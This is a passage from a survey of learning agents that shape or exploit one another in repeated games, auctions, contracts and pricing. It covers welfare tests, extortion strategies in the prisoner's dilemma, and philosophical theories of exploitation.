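The scheme also requires the principal to know when the relationship will end. If the relationship lasted twice as long as planned and the principal kept paying nothing, the agent would stop working at the original end date, and the principal would average only 5/24. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that the advantage the principal can guarantee over the best fixed contract shrinks towards zero as its uncertainty about the end date grows.

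### When both sides gain

Guruganesh and colleagues also prove that in some contract problems the principal's best manipulation leaves both the principal and the agent better off than the best fixed contract. With n levels of effort, total welfare can rise by a factor proportional to n and the agent's payoff by a factor proportional to log n. The result still holds when the payoffs change slightly.

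In this construction, the principal earns nearly the same from every sensible fixed contract, although greater effort by the agent produces far more total welfare. The principal chooses a low-paying contract because it earns very slightly more that way. If it can later stop paying and keep the agent working for a while, generous pay at the start becomes more profitable. The agent then works harder and keeps some of its early earnings.

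Four levels of effort are enough to show this with numbers.

| Effort | Cost to agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Light | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Moderate | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Full | 0.60 | 1 |

By the same calculation as before, the shares at which the agent moves up a level are 16%, 64% and 80%. The best manipulation is to pay 80% for the first four fifths of the time and nothing for the last fifth, when the agent makes a moderate effort.

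| Contract | Principal | Agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% throughout | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 64% throughout | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 80% throughout | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 80% for four fifths of the time, then nothing | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

The principal's best fixed contract pays the agent 16%. Compared with that contract, manipulation raises the principal's payoff by 0.05 and the agent's by 0.12. The principal could take more from the agent by stopping the payments earlier, but the agent would then drop to light effort. Unpaid light effort brings the principal 0.25 per round, less than the 0.26 it already averages under manipulation.

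An agent with no swap regret would do worse here. Because the principal could not manipulate it, the principal would offer 16%, and the agent would earn 0. Guruganesh and colleagues point out that a learning algorithm with a stronger guarantee can therefore lead to a lower payoff, although in many other contract problems being manipulable hurts the agent. The agent would have earned 0.08 more under the 80% contract than it did by being manipulated, but a principal limited to fixed contracts would not have offered that contract.

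### Taking a buyer's whole surplus

A manipulated buyer in an auction does not share in the gain. Braverman and colleagues study a seller who offers one item per round to a buyer whose value for it varies at random. If the buyer is mean-based, the seller can collect almost the full value of the items.

Suppose the buyer values the item at 0.5 or 1 with equal probability. At a fixed price of 0.5 the buyer always buys, and at a fixed price of 1 it buys half the time. Either price earns the seller an average of 0.5 per round, which is its Stackelberg value.

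| Seller's strategy | Seller | Buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Fixed price of 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Manipulation | almost 0.75 | almost 0 | almost 0.75 |

As with the two contracts, the buyer loses 0.25 or nothing, depending on which fixed price is the baseline. But the buyer cannot gain, because the seller takes everything no matter how values are distributed.

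The seller gives the item away to high bidders in the early rounds and charges them very high prices near the end. The free items raise the average payoff from bidding high, so the buyer keeps bidding high after prices rise, even above what the item is worth to it. The method also works against a group of buyers. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) proves that a seller can extract the full expected welfare from any number of mean-based buyers whose values come from the same distribution.

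Braverman and colleagues call their auction unnatural, because in most real formats bidders never gain by bidding above their value. If overbidding never helps and the buyer never does it, the seller's best strategy is to charge winners their own bids and gradually lower the minimum price. The seller can still earn far more this way than with the best fixed price, but in some cases far less than the buyer's full value.

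A buyer can also protect itself by changing how it learns. Braverman and colleagues describe a no-regret algorithm against which the seller can do no better than the best fixed price. Fikioris and his co-authors report that later work found the same protection in even simple no-regret bidding algorithms, if they represent the buyer's bidding strategy in the right way. In the example, a protected buyer would still earn 0 if the seller chose a price of 1.

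## Pareto, total-welfare and individual-rationality tests

Compared with a fixed price of 0.5, manipulating a mean-based buyer moves 0.25 per round from the buyer to the seller. Total welfare is unchanged. The manipulation fails the Pareto test because it leaves the buyer worse off, but it passes the individual-rationality test because the buyer still earns at least the 0 it would get by not bidding.

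For a shaped outcome (u_S, u_L) and a baseline (b_S, b_L), the tests are as follows.

Pareto improvement: u_S ≥ b_S and u_L ≥ b_L, with at least one of the two strictly greater

Higher total welfare: u_S + u_L > b_S + b_L

Individual rationality: u_S ≥ v_S and u_L ≥ v_L

Here v_S and v_L are reference payoffs, usually the players' security levels, which are 1 each in the prisoner's dilemma.

### How the tests relate

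Adding the two Pareto inequalities gives the total-welfare inequality, so every Pareto improvement raises the total. The reverse does not hold, because one player's gain can outweigh the other's loss. Individual rationality sets a minimum payoff for each player but does not require anyone to gain, so two players who defect forever pass this test.

A Pareto improvement also passes the individual-rationality test if the baseline gives both players at least their security levels. If the baseline is lower, the improvement may fail the test. For example, raising a learner's payoff from 0.5 to 0.8 without lowering the shaper's payoff is a Pareto improvement, but the learner still gets less than its security level of 1.

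As an example, let the baseline be two players who each cooperate in a random half of the rounds and earn 2.25.

| Outcome (shaper, learner) | How it arises | Pareto improvement | Higher total | Individually rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | Both always cooperate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4.2, 1.2 | Learner always cooperates, shaper in 40% of rounds | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3.96, 0.90 | DUOS plays a naive learner | No | Yes | No |
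| 1, 1 | Both always defect | No | No | Yes |
| 3, 0.5 | Shaper defects while the learner slowly adapts | No | No | No |

No other combination of answers is possible from this baseline.

### Improving on a baseline and being Pareto-optimal

An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no feasible alternative makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Testing for this means comparing the outcome with every other outcome the game allows, whereas testing for a Pareto improvement means comparing it with one baseline.

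An outcome can improve on the baseline without being Pareto-optimal. POLA earned 3.75 and its naive partner earned 1.26, both more than naive learners earned when paired with each other, but the partner could have earned up to 1.88 without POLA earning less.

An outcome can also be Pareto-optimal without being a Pareto improvement on the baseline. If the shaper always defects and the learner always cooperates, the payoffs are 5 and 0. This is Pareto-optimal because any other outcome would give the shaper less than 5. But the learner is worse off than under mutual defection, which is the only outcome of the four in the table that is not Pareto-optimal.

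Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, proposes judging learning algorithms by whether they converge to a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, where one exists. He considers convergence to just any Nash equilibrium too weak a goal, because many equilibria leave everyone badly off. The equilibrium requirement is important because a player that cooperates forever with a constant defector reaches a Pareto-optimal outcome, but earns 0 and would do better to defect.

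Even a Pareto-optimal equilibrium can be hard to defend. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) describes a game with two such equilibria, one paying the players 15 and 10 and the other 1 and 11. The second equilibrium has a lower total payoff, a wider gap between the players and a lower minimum payoff. It is Pareto-optimal only because the second player would get 10 instead of 11 in the first equilibrium.

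### Rescaling one player's payoffs

The size of the payoff numbers is partly arbitrary unless both players' payoffs measure the same thing, such as money. Multiplying all of the learner's payoffs by 5 changes none of its preferences. A naive learner would make updates five times as large, but dividing its step size by 5 restores its original behaviour.

Total welfare can nevertheless give the opposite verdict, as it does in the example where the shaper defects while the learner slowly adapts.

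| Learner's payoffs | Baseline | Shaped outcome | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1 | 3, 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Multiplied by 5 | 1, 5 | 3, 2.5 | −0.5 |

Total welfare falls whenever the learner's payoffs are multiplied by more than 4, because the shaper's gain of 2 is four times the learner's original loss of 0.5. The Pareto and individual-rationality verdicts stay the same, because the learner's baseline and security level are multiplied by the same factor as its payoff, so it remains below both. Adding a constant to one player's payoffs changes no verdict, because it raises the baseline and the outcome equally.

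Rescaling can also change which outcome has the highest total. With the usual payoffs, mutual cooperation has the highest total, at 6. If the learner's payoffs double, mutual cooperation yields 3 + 6 = 9, but the total is 0 + 10 = 10 when the shaper always cooperates and the learner always defects.

One way to avoid the problem is to multiply the players' gains instead of adding their payoffs. Nash welfare is the product (u_S − d_S)(u_L − d_L), where d_S and d_L are what the players get if they fail to agree. Multiplying the learner's payoffs by 5 multiplies every product by 5, so the ranking of outcomes doesn't change. But this requires choosing another baseline, the disagreement payoffs.

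### The case for and against each test

The Pareto test does not require weighing one player's interests against another's. If an outcome passes, neither player has reason to prefer the baseline. Baumann similarly defends Pareto-optimality as a standard weak enough to be realistic in many settings, since it rules out only outcomes where both players could have been better off.

The main objection to the Pareto test is that an outcome fails if either player loses, however little. With mutual defection as the baseline, M-FOS passes and DUOS fails, although both more than doubled the total payoff and their partners' payoffs differed by only 0.18. The test also favors whoever does well under the baseline. If the shaper gets 4.2 and the learner 1.2 at baseline, a move to mutual cooperation fails because the shaper loses 1.2, although the learner gains 1.8.

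Total welfare counts a point the same whoever receives it. This equal weighting is easiest to defend when players change roles. In the example with payoffs of 3 and 0.5, an agent that is the shaper half the time and the learner half the time averages 1.75, compared with 1 from mutual defection. Even with fixed roles, the shaper could give the learner 0.5 to make up its loss and still get 1.5 more than it would from mutual defection.

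But the test does not require the shaper to hand anything over, and roles often stay fixed. For example, a company with a better algorithm may be the shaper in every encounter. The total is also meaningless without a common unit, as the rescaling example shows.

An outcome passes the individual-rationality test if each player gets at least what it could have secured alone, which is the least it could expect for taking part. Applying the test requires neither a common unit for comparing players' payoffs nor a forecast of what would have happened without shaping. The objection is that this standard is very low, since a shaper can take nearly all of the gain from cooperating and still meet it.

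### When agents optimise different welfare functions

Two agents can both try to do what is best for the pair and still end up with nothing. Stastny and colleagues show this with a version of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers.

| Payoffs (first, second player) | Second chooses Bach | Second chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
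| First chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The Bach concert gives the two players payoffs of 4 and 1, and the Stravinsky concert gives them 2 each. Bach has the higher total, 5 instead of 4, but Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player, who gets 2 instead of 1. With disagreement payoffs of 0, Nash welfare is the product of the players' average payoffs. It is 4 for either concert alone and 4.5 if the players choose between them by tossing a coin they can both see, which gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5.

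If the first player maximises the total and the second maximises the lower payoff, they go to different concerts and both get 0. This outcome fails every test, even though neither player was selfish or tried to exploit the other. Meeting at either concert would have been a Pareto improvement and raised the total, and both players are below their security levels, which are 4/3 for the first player and 2/3 for the second.

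The researchers tested this with agents that had trained separately, using two methods. The first, a form of tit-for-tat, learns a policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and punishes a partner that departs from it. Some of these agents maximised total welfare, and others maximised a measure that penalises inequality. The second method, LOLA, has no explicit welfare function. To avoid favouring one welfare function, the researchers gave a pair the maximum score if its outcome was the best under any of the welfare functions in the experiment.

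In the prisoner's dilemma and Coin Game, which each have one clearly cooperative outcome, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the asymmetric games, agents did slightly worse with unfamiliar partners than with their training partners when both had the same welfare function, and much worse when their welfare functions differed. LOLA agents also did worse with unfamiliar partners, because separate training runs had converged on different Pareto-optimal outcomes.

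Agents can also mistake a different standard of fairness for defection. Stastny and colleagues built a version of Coin Game in which players earn the highest total by always collecting certain coins together, although one player benefits more from them. A partner concerned with equality may sometimes let the other player take a coin alone. The tit-for-tat agents classified some of these moves as defection and punished them.

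Letting an agent accept several welfare functions helped agents coordinate. When such an agent noticed that its partner was following a different welfare function, it picked again from its own list of acceptable ones instead of punishing the partner. In the repeated concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no welfare function in common.

But a flexible agent tends to end up with whatever a stubborn partner prefers. Suppose the first player accepts either concert and the second accepts only Stravinsky, so they both go to Stravinsky and earn 2 each. This is a Pareto improvement over missing each other, but compared with both going to Bach, the stubborn player gains 1 and its partner loses 2. Stastny and colleagues regard this as a basic trade-off, since the flexibility that prevents a breakdown also makes an agent easier to exploit.

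### Formal definitions of cooperation and defection

Several authors have tried to define cooperation or defection precisely enough to settle such cases. The essay *What counts as defection?* starts with a strategy for each player and a set of weights on their payoffs. A player defects by making a move that raises the player's own payoff but lowers the weighted sum of payoffs. The players cooperate if they keep to their strategies even though at least one of them could gain by defecting.

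With equal weights, leaving mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is a defection, because the player gains 2 and the total falls from 6 to 5. A Pareto improvement is never a defection, because it cannot lower the weighted sum. But the definition also counts self-defence as defection. If the shaper always defects and the learner always cooperates, a learner that switches to defecting gains 1 and lowers the shaper's payoff by 4. This switch is a defection unless the learner's payoff has at least four times the weight of the shaper's.

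The definition also excludes some familiar cases of cooperation. Under it, no player can defect from a Nash equilibrium, because no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Mutual tit-for-tat is an equilibrium of the repeated game between patient players, so if a strategy covers the whole game, the players have no opportunity to defect and therefore do not count as cooperating. The essay does not specify the weights or the strategies from which to measure a change. It also holds the other players' strategies fixed, which leaves out the changes in those strategies that a shaper relies on.

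Baumann instead measures how much an agent cares about its partner. An agent with degree of cooperativeness α maximises

V₁ + α · V₂

where V₁ is its own expected payoff, V₂ is its partner's, and α runs from 0 for full defection to 1 for full cooperation. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator costs the agent 2 and gives its partner 3, so the agent does it if α is above ⅔. Cooperating with a defector costs 1 and gives 4, so an α above ¼ is enough.

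Baumann suggests that agents estimate their partner's α and roughly match it, a gradual form of tit-for-tat. The formula uses the sum of payoffs as the common goal, but he notes that the agents could agree on another welfare function. The measure also depends on the scale of the payoffs, and it describes an agent's motives rather than their results. LOLA-OM optimizes only its own payoff, so its α is 0, yet a naive learner paired with it still received 2.60.

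Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, ask how selfish agents can be before they no longer prefer to cooperate. Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest s at which every agent still prefers to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent facing a cooperator gets 3 by cooperating and 5s by defecting, so the limit is 0.6. This matches Baumann's threshold of ⅔, because an agent that keeps 60% of its own payoff and receives 40% of its partner's gives the partner's payoff two thirds as much weight as its own.

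Larger games have no single move called "cooperate", so Willis and colleagues judge cooperation by the unweighted sum of rewards. They train agents at many values of s, including one at which all agents share rewards equally, and look for the largest s whose total is not statistically worse than the best they measured. The reference point is therefore the best total found in training, which may be lower than the best possible. In one game, lowering s from 0.33 to 0.29 raised the average total from 295 to 540, the highest average at any s tested.

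Clifton and Riché's *Towards cooperation in learning games* applies the idea to learning. In their account, the people who deploy the agents choose the learning algorithms. Ideally, the pair of algorithms maximises a welfare function and neither side would gain by switching. An agent defects if its policy differs from the one a welfare-maximising algorithm would currently be using. A selfish shaper could therefore be defecting even while its partner gains.

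Clifton and Riché's agents see only each other's moves, so each tests statistically whether its partner is learning the cooperative policy and punishes it for one episode if it fails the test. In the prisoner's dilemma and Coin Game, the agents cooperated with copies of themselves. They also deterred an opponent that knew the test and defected whenever it expected to escape detection, and this opponent eventually learned to cooperate. Clifton and Riché used the sum of payoffs as the welfare function but leave the choice of function open. The parties have to agree beforehand on that function and on the kind of algorithm that counts as cooperative, or they face the problem that Stastny and colleagues describe.

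### Benefits for sellers, costs for buyers

An outcome can pass any of these tests and still harm someone the test leaves out. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers of the same item and a single buyer, who always buys from the cheaper one. One seller, the learner, sets its prices with a no-regret algorithm. The other, the shaper, commits to choosing its price at random from a fixed distribution. It never reacts to the learner, so it cannot threaten to punish a price cut.

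The shaper can keep prices high by making it unprofitable for the learner to cut them. Suppose that costs are zero, that sellers can charge anything up to 1, and that the shaper's price exceeds any price x between c and 1 with probability c/x. A learner charging x then earns x · c/x = c whatever x it chooses, so it gains nothing by going lower. With a tiny adjustment, the shaper can make a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. The learner then wins the sale only when the shaper charges the full 1, which happens with probability c, and the shaper wins the rest. The average payoffs are

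u_S = ∫ p · (c/p²) dp, from p = c to p = 1, which equals c · ln(1/c)

u_L = c

The shaper earns the most at c = 1/e, where both sellers earn 1/e, or about 0.37. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found almost exactly these payoffs when they calculated the best commitment for games with up to 200 price levels.

Without the shaper's commitment, prices would be far lower. The same paper proves that if both sellers use mean-based no-regret algorithms, prices fall to the competitive level, at most 0.02 with 100 price levels. In the table, that price is rounded down to 0 and the buyer values the item at 1.

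| | Shaper | Learner | Sellers' total | Buyer | Total for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive prices | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shaper commits | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1 |

If only the sellers are counted, the commitment is a Pareto improvement, and they share the gain equally. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues write that the shaper is "implicitly cooperating" with the learner, not exploiting it. If the buyer is counted too, the commitment fails the Pareto test because the buyer is worse off. It still passes the total-welfare test, because the buyer's loss exactly equals the sellers' gain and the total is unchanged. It also passes the individual-rationality test, because the buyer still does better than by not buying.

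Total welfare would fall if higher prices drove buyers away. In an example by Hartline, sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 face buyers whose values vary, and the coordinated prices exclude some buyers who would have bought at competitive prices. Each lost sale to a buyer who values the item above its cost lowers everyone's combined payoff.

Researchers disagree about whether to call such pricing collusion. Hartline points out that a seller strategically committing to high prices looks the same as one that charges too much out of ignorance. He proposes that regulators check whether each seller's own behaviour is competitive, meaning that its swap regret vanishes. The seller that set the high prices fails this check, while one that best-responds to them passes. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" for any outcome with prices above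 the competitive level, and cites an argument that the harm to consumers comes from the prices, not from the algorithms that produce them. By that standard, the buyer's loss matters whether or not the sellers meant to cooperate.

### Extortion that leads to cooperation

The losers may also be learners that a shaper met earlier. Meulemans and colleagues trained shapers in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. Against naive learners, the shapers developed extortion, in which the partner gains by cooperating but the shaper gains more. When two of these shapers then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and they moved from extortion to mutual cooperation.

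Shapers trained in a group that included naive learners learned to cooperate with one another, while a group made up only of shapers stayed in mutual defection. Playing naive learners taught the shapers that their moves could change a partner's later behaviour, which made constant defection less attractive. Playing other shapers then made extortion less attractive.

Weis and colleagues found a similar path without separate groups of shapers and naive learners. Their agents are neural networks that take the history of a 100-round match as input and can adapt to a partner during the match. Training also changes the networks between matches, so the same agent can be a learner within a match and a shaper over the course of training. Each agent played half its matches against another learning agent and half against simple fixed strategies, each defined by five random probabilities of cooperating.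 The agents had to work out from their partner's moves which kind they were facing.

With two different training methods, the agents learned to cooperate with one another, in results averaged over ten runs. The researchers then removed parts of the set-up to see what caused this:

- When they took away the fixed strategies, the learning agents ended in mutual defection.
- When they told each agent at the start whom it was facing, the agents again ended in mutual defection.

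In both cases, the agents had lost their reason to adapt during a match. To see what would happen next, Weis and colleagues trained an agent against the fixed strategies until it adapted well, froze its network and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one. It earned about 0.9 per round with one training method, less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation, and about 1.25 with the other. With the second method, the frozen agent could have earned at most 0.5, because no feasible outcome that gives the new agent 1.25 gives the frozen agent more.

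Two of these extorting agents then trained against each other and became more cooperative, but with the second training method, some pairs later fell back into mutual defection. The experiments support the explanation that mutual extortion can lead to cooperation, but they do not show that it does so reliably.

Whether the later cooperation makes up for the earlier extortion depends partly on who bears the loss. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and −1, mutual defection gives each player 2 per round. Suppose a shaper defects for ten rounds while the learner cooperates in five of them. The shaper earns 30 instead of 20 and the learner earns 5 instead of 20, so the pair loses 5 in total. Now suppose two shapers each do this to a different learner and then cooperate with each other, each gaining 1 per round over mutual defection.

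| | Two shapers | Two learners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the extortion | +20 | −30 | −10 |
| After 5 rounds of mutual cooperation | +30 | −30 | 0 |
| After 10 rounds of mutual cooperation | +40 | −30 | +10 |

From the sixth round of cooperation, total welfare is higher than under mutual defection. However long the shapers cooperate, the outcome is never a Pareto improvement, because the learners take no part in the later rounds. If two agents had instead extorted each other in turn, each would have gained 10 and lost 15. Five rounds of cooperation would have made up for each agent's net loss of 5, and from the sixth round the outcome would have been a Pareto improvement as well as an increase in total welfare.

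In Weis and colleagues' mixed group, the learning agents can extort and be extorted, so those that lose early may benefit later. Agents with fixed strategies cannot benefit in this way, and the learning agents mostly defect against those that do not retaliate. In Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, the shapers cooperate among themselves but still extort the naive learners.

An extorted agent can still earn more than it would with a different partner. Meulemans and colleagues also tested a game in which two agents harvest apples, which grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. Their shapers got naive learners to do more of the cleaning and attack less often. The naive learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods, so both sides gained relative to that baseline.

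An agent may not have to extort a real partner to learn to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues explain LOLA's success in similar terms, except that LOLA only simulates the naive learner, by calculating how its actual partner would change over the next few updates. When LOLA looked a few updates ahead, two LOLA agents learned to cooperate without extorting a separate group of learners. When it looked 20 updates ahead, the agents tried to extort each other and both did badly. The policy they had learned also extorted a real naive learner.

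## Unequal division of a shared gain

Shaping can leave both players better off than mutual defection while giving one of them most of the gain. This is a Pareto improvement and gives each player at least its security level, so it passes tests that one might expect exploitation to fail. The standard example is extortion, in which the shaper keeps a fixed, larger share of the joint gain.

### How extortion works

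Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player in a long repeated game can enforce the following relation between the average payoffs, whatever the other player does:

u_S − P = χ(u_L − P)

P is the payoff for mutual defection, which is 1 here. The shaper chooses the extortion factor χ (chi), which must be at least 1. With χ = 3, the shaper's gain over mutual defection is always three times the learner's.

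The shaper needs to remember only the previous round. Its strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of that round. Press and Dyson give this example for χ = 3.

| Previous round (shaper, learner) | Shaper's probability of cooperating | Change from its previous move | Shaper's payoff minus 1 | Learner's payoff minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 22/26 | −4/26 | 2 | 2 |
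| Cooperate, defect | 13/26 | −13/26 | −1 | 4 |
| Defect, cooperate | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 | −1 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, cooperation is 1 and defection is 0, so a drop from certain cooperation to cooperating with probability 22/26 is a change of −4/26. The relation follows in three steps.

1. Over a long match, the changes must average zero. Otherwise the shaper's rate of cooperation would keep rising or falling, and it cannot go above 1 or below 0.
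2. In every row, the change equals the shaper's gain minus three times the learner's gain, divided by 26. After mutual cooperation, for example, it is (2 − 3 · 2)/26 = −4/26.
3. The shaper's gain minus three times the learner's gain must therefore also average zero, so u_S − 1 = 3(u_L − 1).

The learner's strategy affects how often each row occurs, but not the relation. Press and Dyson prove that the learner cannot escape this relation by remembering more rounds or changing its play quickly.

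If the learner always cooperates, only the first and third rows occur. The changes average zero when the shaper cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds, which gives

u_S = 7/11 · 3 + 4/11 · 5 = 41/11 ≈ 3.73

u_L = 7/11 · 3 + 4/11 · 0 = 21/11 ≈ 1.91

Compared with mutual defection, the shaper gains 2.73 and the learner gains 0.91, a quarter of the joint gain. The learner has no better reply, because under the relation it can raise its own payoff only by raising the shaper's, and (3.73, 1.91) is on the feasible frontier, so no outcome gives both players more. Compared with mutual cooperation, however, the learner earns 1.09 less and the shaper earns 0.73 more.

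Other extortion factors lead to the following payoffs when the learner always cooperates.

| χ | Shaper | Learner | Learner's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 33% |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 25% |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 17% |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 9% |

Tit-for-tat is a strategy with χ = 1. As χ grows, the shaper's payoff approaches 4⅓ and the learner's approaches 1, so the learner has less reason to cooperate.

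### Accepting or refusing the terms

DUOS had to keep changing its policy to maintain a naive learner's cooperation, but an extortioner can keep its strategy fixed and let the learner adapt. Press and Dyson simulated this with χ = 5, and the extortioner reached its highest possible payoff of 3.94 in every run. They did not prove that this always happens.

A learner that expects the shaper to respond can refuse to cooperate. Constant defection lowers the learner's payoff by 0.91 per round and the shaper's by 2.73, so a shaper that notices may offer a lower χ. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or reject it, leaving both with nothing. *Outlearning extortioners* likewise proposes that unbending strategies can lead to fairness and cooperation. But if the shaper never changes its strategy, refusing only lowers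 the learner's payoff.

People also accept extortion under some conditions. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs that used either extortionate or generous strategies. Once people had learned the game, they cooperated with both kinds of program at similar rates. When the matches were long and people knew that they faced a computer, the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs had a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

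### Harmful and mutually beneficial exploitation

Game theorists often use "exploit" in a neutral sense, in which a chess player who exploits a weak defence does nothing wrong. Philosophers usually mean something stronger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), to exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them.

Harmful exploitation leaves the victim worse off than before and worse off than it was entitled to be. In mutually beneficial exploitation, both sides gain but the terms are unfair. If a naive learner would otherwise have earned 1 from mutual defection, earning 0.90 against DUOS harmed it. The learner gains when it faces an extortioner with χ = 3, so calling that episode exploitative requires an argument that the division is unfair.

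The encyclopedia illustrates mutually beneficial exploitation with a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is better off than with no sale, but worse off than with a sale at a fair price. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whose 1996 book shaped much of this debate, holds that which baseline is used makes little difference to the final moral judgement. In his view, the seller acted wrongly either way, whether by failing to help the hiker enough or by making the hiker worse off than a fair sale would have.

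Extortion has the same structure. The learner is 0.91 better off than under mutual defection and, if mutual cooperation is the fair arrangement, 1.09 worse off than it should be. A researcher who uses this baseline has to defend the claim that equal payoffs are fair. The players' identical positions in the prisoner's dilemma support that claim, but the fair arrangement is in dispute in the concert game, where one outcome pays 4 and 1 and the other 2 and 2.

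### Why an unfair deal might be worse than none

It is hard to see how an unfair deal could be morally worse than no deal if both sides gain from it. Suppose someone sells generators at inflated prices after a natural disaster. The buyers would rather pay those prices than go without, and few people would blame the seller for staying at home. The underlying principle, which philosophers call the non-worseness claim, is that dealing with someone cannot be worse than not dealing with them if one has a right not to deal, both sides benefit and consent, and nobody else suffers.

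Most exploitation theorists doubt this claim, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Accepting it does not necessarily excuse the seller, because the people who stayed at home may have been more at fault than they seemed. Similarly, a shaper that always defects leaves its partner with a payoff of 1, less than the partner would get from an extortioner with χ = 3. If extortion cannot be worse than constant defection, then either this extortion is less wrong than it appears or constant defection is more wrong.

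The claim's conditions are hard to check in a shaping episode. A researcher needs to know what each player would have earned if they had never met, and the payoff from constant defection doesn't show this because a player who always defects is still playing the game. Consent is also doubtful, because a naive learner cooperates when its payoff rises in that direction, without considering an offer or being able to reject one.

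Even if extortion is wrong, preventing it could hurt the learner. The encyclopedia makes this point about vulnerable people who lose their best option when someone bans an exploitative deal. Similarly, in the contract example with four levels of effort, an agent that the principal could not manipulate would have earned nothing. An alternative is to make the vulnerable side less dependent on the deal, for example by giving workers a safety net. For a learner, that could mean access to other partners or a better learning algorithm.

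### The price in a fair market

Wertheimer tests fairness against a hypothetical competitive market in which neither side takes special advantage of the other's ignorance or vulnerability. A price that such a market would produce is not exploitative, although it may be unjust for other reasons.

The χ that competition produces depends on how many shapers and learners there are. If several extortionate shapers compete for one learner, which can choose the lowest χ on offer, each has a reason to undercut the others until χ reaches 1, where both players earn 3. They cannot go lower, because the shaper would then have to cooperate after mutual cooperation with a probability above 1. If learners outnumber shapers, competition among the learners could push χ up and leave each of them earning little more than 1.

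Critics object that unequal knowledge and pressure do not always make a price unfair. Universities sell knowledge that their students lack, and someone who forgot lunch may pay more for a sandwich. By the same reasoning, a shaper does not necessarily offer unfair terms just because it understands the learner's algorithm better. Applying Wertheimer's test requires evidence about which other partners were available, what each player knew, and how the learner came to need this shaper.

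### Roemer's withdrawal test

The economist John Roemer looked for the source of exploitation in the distribution of property instead of in the terms of each deal. His test imagines a group leaving society and taking a specified share of its assets. The rest of society exploits the group if all of the following hold:

- The group would be better off after leaving.
- The rest would be worse off if the group left.
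- The rest dominates the group.
- The rest would also be worse off if it left with only what it already owns, a condition that Roemer added later.

The result depends on what the group may take with it when it leaves. Feudal serfs would have gained by leaving with their own land and labour, because they would have stopped paying their lords. To test for exploitation under capitalism, Roemer lets workers take an equal share of all transferable property. An even stricter version also gives them an equal share of skills and talents.

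In a population where each extortioner plays one naive learner with χ = 3, the learners earn 1.91 each and the shapers earn 3.73. If the learners left with only their present abilities and played one another, they would mostly defect and earn roughly 1.1 each, so they are not exploited under this version of the test. If they could take an equal share of the shapers' know-how, they might earn 3 each, because, as Press and Dyson point out, two players who both understand these strategies can agree to hold each other's payoff at 3. The shapers, playing among themselves, could average at most 3 instead of 3.73. The learners would then count as exploited, provided that the shapers also dominate them.

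Whether an unequal division counts as exploitation depends on whether an algorithm is an asset that players ought to share. Software complicates this question because a learner could copy the shaper's program without depriving the shaper of it. A researcher also needs to know what would happen after the learners left, which may require a separate experiment.

Roemer included domination to avoid calling one group the exploiter of another when the two hardly interact. In a counterexample by Jon Elster, a puritan group works long hours only because its members enjoy looking down on an idle group. The idle group works little because it wrongly believes that hard work makes the puritans' way of life grim. If the groups separated with equal assets, the idle group would be better off and the puritans worse off, yet neither seems to exploit the other.

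Others object that exploitation does not require an unjust distribution of assets. A rescuer who demands a stranded traveller's entire fortune seems to exploit the traveller even if bad planning caused the emergency. Defenders of Roemer's approach can reply that a duty to rescue makes the demand unjust, or accept that such cases are not exploitation.

### Domination and doubts about unfairness

Nicholas Vrousalis argues that exploitation is a way of enriching oneself through domination, in which one party gets another to treat its power over them as a reason to act. On his account, exploitation does not have to be unfair, so how evenly a gain is divided does not determine whether one party exploited the other.

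Applying this account to shaping requires evidence about how the learner chooses its moves. A player that understands an extortioner's threat and gives in to it fits Vrousalis's description. A naive learner doesn't represent the shaper as having power, or even as an agent with goals. On a strict reading, the shaper dominates the more sophisticated player but not the naive one, although both may end up with 1.91. Someone who considers the naive learner the clearer victim would have to loosen the definition or explain the wrong in another way.

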